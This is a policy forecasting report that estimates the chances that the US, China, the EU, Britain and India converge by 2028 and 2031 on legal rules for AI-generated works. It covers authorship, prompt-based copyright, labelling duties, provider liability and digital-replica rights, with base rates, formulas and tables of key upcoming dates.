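No treaty on AI output is in sight and few companies are asking for a common rule on ownership, so the outcome depends on separate decisions by judges and legislators in each jurisdiction. Each question below has a test that readers can apply on 31 December 2028 and again on 31 December 2031. Only rules in force on the test date count, not bills, consultations or ministers' promises.

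The percentages are this report's own judgements, made without estimates from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus that could serve as a check. Most start from a base rate. Earlier cases, from software to data protection, suggest a 14% to 33% chance that four of the five governments will share a rule eight years after the first one acts on a question that divides them.

The estimates for 2028 are far lower than those for 2031 because official timetables keep slipping. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in Jason Allen's case by the third quarter of 2026, but none appears to have come. India's committee missed its February 2026 date for a paper on copyright in AI output. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 8 October that a separate consultation paper on AI would appear within a month. The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced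 AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Britain's consultation on digital replicas missed its summer start. The EU's rules on visible notices, however, took effect on the planned day.

### An AI system as author

Thaler's patent campaign gives a rough base rate of about 7%, since he filed in more than a dozen jurisdictions and only South Africa accepted a machine as inventor. That overstates the chance here, because the South African office never examined whether a machine can be an inventor. The United States and India refused because a machine cannot own property or transfer it, and only legislation is likely to change that.

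The chance that any of the five will recognise an AI system as an author is 1% by 2028 and 2% by 2031. This would take a statute, a judgment that no higher court has reversed or an office's settled practice that names the system itself as author. A single register entry doesn't count, because a clerk could make one by mistake, as India's copyright office once did with RAGHAV.

### Repeal of the British clause

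Britain and the seven jurisdictions that copied section 9(3) all appear to have kept it. With no repeals in eight cases, Laplace's rule gives a 10% chance of repeal. That is too low for Britain, because its government has proposed repeal in a published report and few AI companies have defended the clause.

The obstacles to repeal are limited time and low priority. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, there is no firm commitment behind the proposal. The UK Government also says it will not reform copyright law until it is confident that the changes will meet its economic objectives. That caution mainly concerns AI training, but it also affects the clause. Repeal needs an Act of Parliament, and Parliament is unlikely to pass one for this alone, so the repeal would probably be part of a larger bill on AI and copyright. Including it would add almost no political difficulty, but disagreement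 over training could delay the whole bill for years. A general election is also due by August 2029, and a new government may have other plans.

The chance of repeal is 15% by 2028 and 50% by 2031. If the clause is still in force at the end of 2028, the chance of repeal by 2031 should fall to about 41%, because 35 of the remaining 85 percentage points are for repeal in 2029–2031.

### The appeal in Delhi

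The Registrar held that an AI-generated work can be original and that its author is the person who caused it to be created. That reading stays in force unless a court or Parliament rejects it, so India would remain among the countries that grant protection if the courts took a long time to rule.

| What happens to the Registrar's reading | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| A high court or the Supreme Court endorses it | 25% | 45% |
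| A court or Parliament rejects it | 5% | 10% |
| Nobody rules on the point | 70% | 45% |

No Indian court has decided a comparable appeal, so there is no useful base rate. The hearing that Thyagarajan reported for March 2027 is only the next step, and the judge could dismiss the appeal because DABUS is not a legal person, without ruling on originality. If a court does rule on originality, endorsement is more likely than rejection, because rejection would leave the Act's clause on computer-generated works with little effect. The most likely basis for rejection is the *Modak* test.

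### The agreement index for works with no human author

The expected index for this question depends on how likely Britain and India are to switch to refusing copyright. Provisionally counting the EU with the United States and China as refusing it gives a three-to-two split and an index of 0.4. The index rises to 0.6 if only one of Britain and India switches and to 1 if both do.

Let p be the chance that Britain switches and q the chance that India does. If the two decisions are independent, the expected index is

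0.4(1−p)(1−q) + 0.6[p(1−q) + q(1−p)] + pq

which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2(p + q) + 0.2pq.

For 2028, p is 0.15 and q is 0.05, which gives an expected index of 0.44. For 2031, p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, which gives 0.53. The 2031 figure is a weighted average of the only three possible values. The index has a 45% chance of staying at 0.4, a 50% chance of reaching 0.6 and a 5% chance of reaching 1.

| Chance that Britain switches (p) | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
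|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Two people who agree about India would differ by only about 0.14 on the index if one thought British repeal nearly certain and the other thought it unlikely. They would differ far more on the chance that four jurisdictions will share the rule, which is p + q − pq. That chance is 55% at the central estimates, 28% if p, the chance of British repeal, is 0.2, and 82% if p is 0.8.

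How the EU is classified matters about as much as how Britain is classified. If the EU is left out as undecided, the index today is 0.33 and the expected value for 2031 is 0.45. If the Court of Justice unexpectedly allowed copyright without a human author, three jurisdictions would grant protection and two would refuse it, and the expected index would be 0.41. Such a ruling has perhaps a 3% chance by 2031, and it is much more likely that no one will have asked the court to decide. If the EU is counted only after the court rules, the chance that four jurisdictions share the rule is about 30% instead of 55%, assuming an even chance that the court rules against protection by 2031.

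### Prompts alone in the United States and China

The two countries would agree if American law allowed someone who only writes prompts and picks a result to be an author, or if China's highest court ruled that such a person can never be one.

An American change is the more likely of the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), updated in mid-November, describes the question as unsettled and notes that judges need not adopt the Copyright Office's reading of the Act. Allen's case is the first chance for a judge to depart from that reading. He has about a 10% chance of a judgment that prompts can be enough for copyright protection, because the judge can uphold the Office on narrower grounds and an agency's reasoned decision is hard to overturn.

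Other disputes will follow. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that somebody made with seven prompts. A ruling against seven prompts would do little to settle claims by people who prompt at length, such as Allen, who used 624.

The U.S. Copyright Office may do more than the courts to change the American position. It limited its conclusion to the technology available in early 2025, so it can accept step-by-step editing with newer tools without admitting that it was wrong about Midjourney. There is a 25% chance that by 2031 American law will accept some works made by prompting alone, and a 10% chance that China will rule them out. Together these give a 30% chance that the two countries will have the same answer in 2031, compared with 10% in 2028.

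Even if these two agreed, at least two of the EU, Britain and India would have to adopt the same rule for four jurisdictions to share one. None of those three has a settled rule on prompts. The chance of four sharing a rule by 2031 is 15%, at the low end of the base rate.

### A fourth country with a labelling duty

For this question, a labelling duty is a national or EU-wide law that requires somebody to mark AI-generated images, sound and video with a visible notice or a hidden mark. A law that covers only advertisements or elections does not count. The EU, China and India have such a duty, so one more adoption would be enough.

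Britain has a 5% chance of adopting a national marking duty by 2028 and a 30% chance by 2031. Its taskforce is aiming for best practice, and governments that start with a voluntary code usually give it a few years before legislating. The United States has a 5% chance by 2028 and a 20% chance by 2031. The most plausible route there is a bargain in which Congress overrides state AI laws and in return adopts a light marking duty, perhaps modelled on California's.

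The same formula applies because the split is again three to two. With p at 0.3 and q at 0.2, the expected index for 2031 is 0.51, and the chance that at least four jurisdictions have a duty is 44%. Both figures are higher than earlier technologies would suggest, because most of the spread has already happened.

The estimates depend heavily on the test's wording. If only visible notices count, the chance of an American duty drops to 5%, because of the First Amendment, and the chance of a British one drops to 20%. The chance of a fourth duty is then about 25%.

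Companies will probably move sooner than legislators. There is an 85% chance that at the end of 2028 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI will all be putting hidden marks in the images their systems generate for British users, whether or not British law requires it. The index would not reflect this practice.

### Will the EU court follow its adviser on chatbot answers?

This question should be answered first, because the Court of Justice usually rules within months of an Advocate General's opinion, which would put the judgment in *Like Company v Google* in 2027. Who wins the case will be a poor guide to the rule the court adopts. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported the opinion as a defeat for Google, although Like Company would probably lose under the test the opinion proposes. The forecast is therefore about whether the judges accept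 that a chatbot's answer can infringe the press publishers' right when it reuses the expression of an article the chatbot has fetched.

The court agrees with its advisers more often than not. Szpunar also reached his conclusion in separate steps, and the judges could reject one of them and still reach the same result. He treated fetching a page to answer a user as an online use of a press publication, then asked whether the temporary copies made along the way need permission, and finally whether the answer reproduces the article. Schrepel criticized the unsourced claims about the market, which gives the judges a reason to write a shorter judgment that leaves those claims out.

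There is a 75% chance that the court will hold that such answers can infringe. There is a 45% chance that it will both hold this and adopt Szpunar's test in substance, with its exception for facts retold in new words. There is a 10% chance that it will hold that such answers do not infringe, and a 15% chance that it will leave the point open or the case will end without a ruling.

None of these results alone would change the agreement index, because the EU already provisionally counts as a jurisdiction where the provider can be liable. A ruling in favor of publishers would make that classification firmer.

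### Copied works and copied people

The EU and China now hold providers directly liable for at least some output that copies a work. For the rules to converge, two of the other three jurisdictions would have to do the same. The chance of such a rule by 2031 is 40% in the United States and 35% each in Britain and India.

The American figure is lower than the number of lawsuits might suggest. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of more than 150 against AI companies, but they are generally about training, and rich defendants can settle before an appeals court rules. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. In Britain, Getty's appeal will not settle who is liable for output. The chance that four of the five will hold providers liable by 2031 is about 25%, which allows for the possibility that a higher German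 court or the Court of Justice will reject the Munich approach.

Convergence on digital replicas would also require two of the other three to follow China and India, which give people a national right to stop commercial use of an AI copy, though India's is provisional. The United States has a 40% chance of creating such a right by 2031. The bill has supporters in both parties, and the White House suggested in March 2026 that Congress protect people against unauthorised use of their voice or likeness, as Giella reports. Britain has a 35% chance, since its government is only considering whether a new right would help. An EU-wide right has a 15% chance, because it would need a proposal from the Commission and Denmark has so far legislated only for itself. The chance that at least two of the three will act is about 20%.

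### The three outcomes

The table splits the fourth question into its two parts. The 2031 figure includes the chance of following a dominant jurisdiction, which is shown in the column to the right.

| Question | At least four alike by end of 2028 | At least four alike by end of 2031 | Of which, by following one jurisdiction | Lasting difference in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright with no human author | 20% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
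| Authorship through prompts alone | 2% | 15% | 1% | 85% |
| General labelling duty | 10% | 45% | 5% | 55% |
| Provider liable for copied works | 2% | 25% | 1% | 75% |
| National right over digital replicas | 1% | 20% | 2% | 80% |

The estimate in the first row is a little below the formula's 55% because the EU court could rule unexpectedly, or the United States or China could create some protection for AI output. In 2031, lasting difference is more likely than convergence on every question except the first, where the two are equally likely.

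The chance of following one jurisdiction is small on every issue, partly because the test is demanding. On labelling, China's rules came first, so even a British or American duty openly modelled on the EU's would not meet it. The 5% covers the narrower case of machine-readable marks, where the EU has a stronger claim to be first. On works with no human author, Britain would probably repeal its clause for its own reasons. The 3% allows for ministers citing American or European law to justify the repeal.

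### Dates that should change the estimates

Some of the events below have fixed dates, and the rest are likely in 2027.

| When | Event | How the estimates should move |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A new US Congress begins, and unpassed bills lapse | A replica bill with White House support raises the American chance of a right from 40% to 50% |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the EU code must make their marks easier to detect across companies | A system that works raises the chance of a British labelling duty from 30% to 35% |
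| March 2027 | Delhi High Court hears Thaler's appeal | If the judge agrees to examine originality, the chance that India switches by 2031 rises from 10% to 20% |
| Probably 2027 | Court of Justice rules in *Like Company* | A finding that chatbot answers do not infringe cuts the chance of a shared rule on copied works from 25% to 15% |
| Probably 2027 | A judge decides *Allen v. Perlmutter* | A ruling that prompts can be enough raises the chance of US–China agreement by 2031 from 30% to about 60%; a defeat for Allen lowers it only to 27% |
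| Probably 2027 | Britain's Court of Appeal decides *Getty* | A finding that a model contains copies raises the British chance of provider liability from 35% to 45% |
| No date | Britain's labelling taskforce reports | A recommendation to legislate raises the chance of a British duty from 30% to 45% |
| By August 2029 | British general election | A winning party that has promised an AI and copyright bill brings the chance of repeal by 2031 back to 50% |

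Allen's defeat would change the estimate little because it is the expected result. A win would change it about ten times as much, though an appeal could still overturn the ruling.

### How the forecast could fail

The British and Indian decisions may not be independent. India's clause closely resembles Britain's, so a British repeal would give Indian critics an argument against their own. Suppose India had an 18% chance of switching after a British repeal and a 2% chance without one. Its overall chance would still be 10%, and the expected index would rise only from 0.53 to 0.54. But the chance that at least one of the two switches would fall from 55% to 51%, because India would switch mostly in cases where Britain already had.

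The base rates could also mislead, since in the two fastest cases, software and chips, the rule first spread because of American pressure. If Washington demanded protection for AI output in trade talks, the estimates for authorship would be far too low or would point the wrong way, depending on what it asked for. A treaty is less likely to upset the forecast, since WIPO has no draft on the subject and five years is a short time to negotiate a treaty.

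Small changes in how an outcome is scored can shift its probability more than any event in the table of dates except a win for Allen. Counting only visible notices lowers the chance of a shared labelling duty by 20 percentage points, and requiring a European ruling lowers the calculated chance for works with no human author by 25. Even using the same tests, a sensible forecaster could differ from the central figures by 15 points on most rows.

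Advances in AI are the largest source of error in these forecasts. The legal tests assume that a person writes prompts and looks at the results. If a system works for days on a broad goal and returns a finished game or program, that person has few creative choices to point to. More output would then count as having no human author, including software that companies value highly. If courts refused, the industry could persuade Congress to protect it. The United States would then join Britain and India in protecting such work, and the index for that question would stay at 0.4 with a different majority. Repeal in Britain would no longer put four jurisdictions in agreement.

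Better tools could instead bring the American and Chinese answers together before 2031, because step-by-step editing strengthens the user's claim to be an author. Which effect is stronger depends on whether people mostly use AI to carry out detailed instructions or to avoid giving them.

Labelling has a different weakness, which is that if most pictures and recordings involve AI, a notice on all of them tells viewers little. Governments may then prefer to certify what people made without it. The UK Government is already discussing labels for human-created content alongside labels for AI content. A country that certified only human-made work would count as having no labelling duty under the test used here, even though its viewers might be better informed. Fast progress also has a more immediate effect, as India's late consultation paper shows. Officials postpone decisions because the systems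 they meant to regulate have changed.
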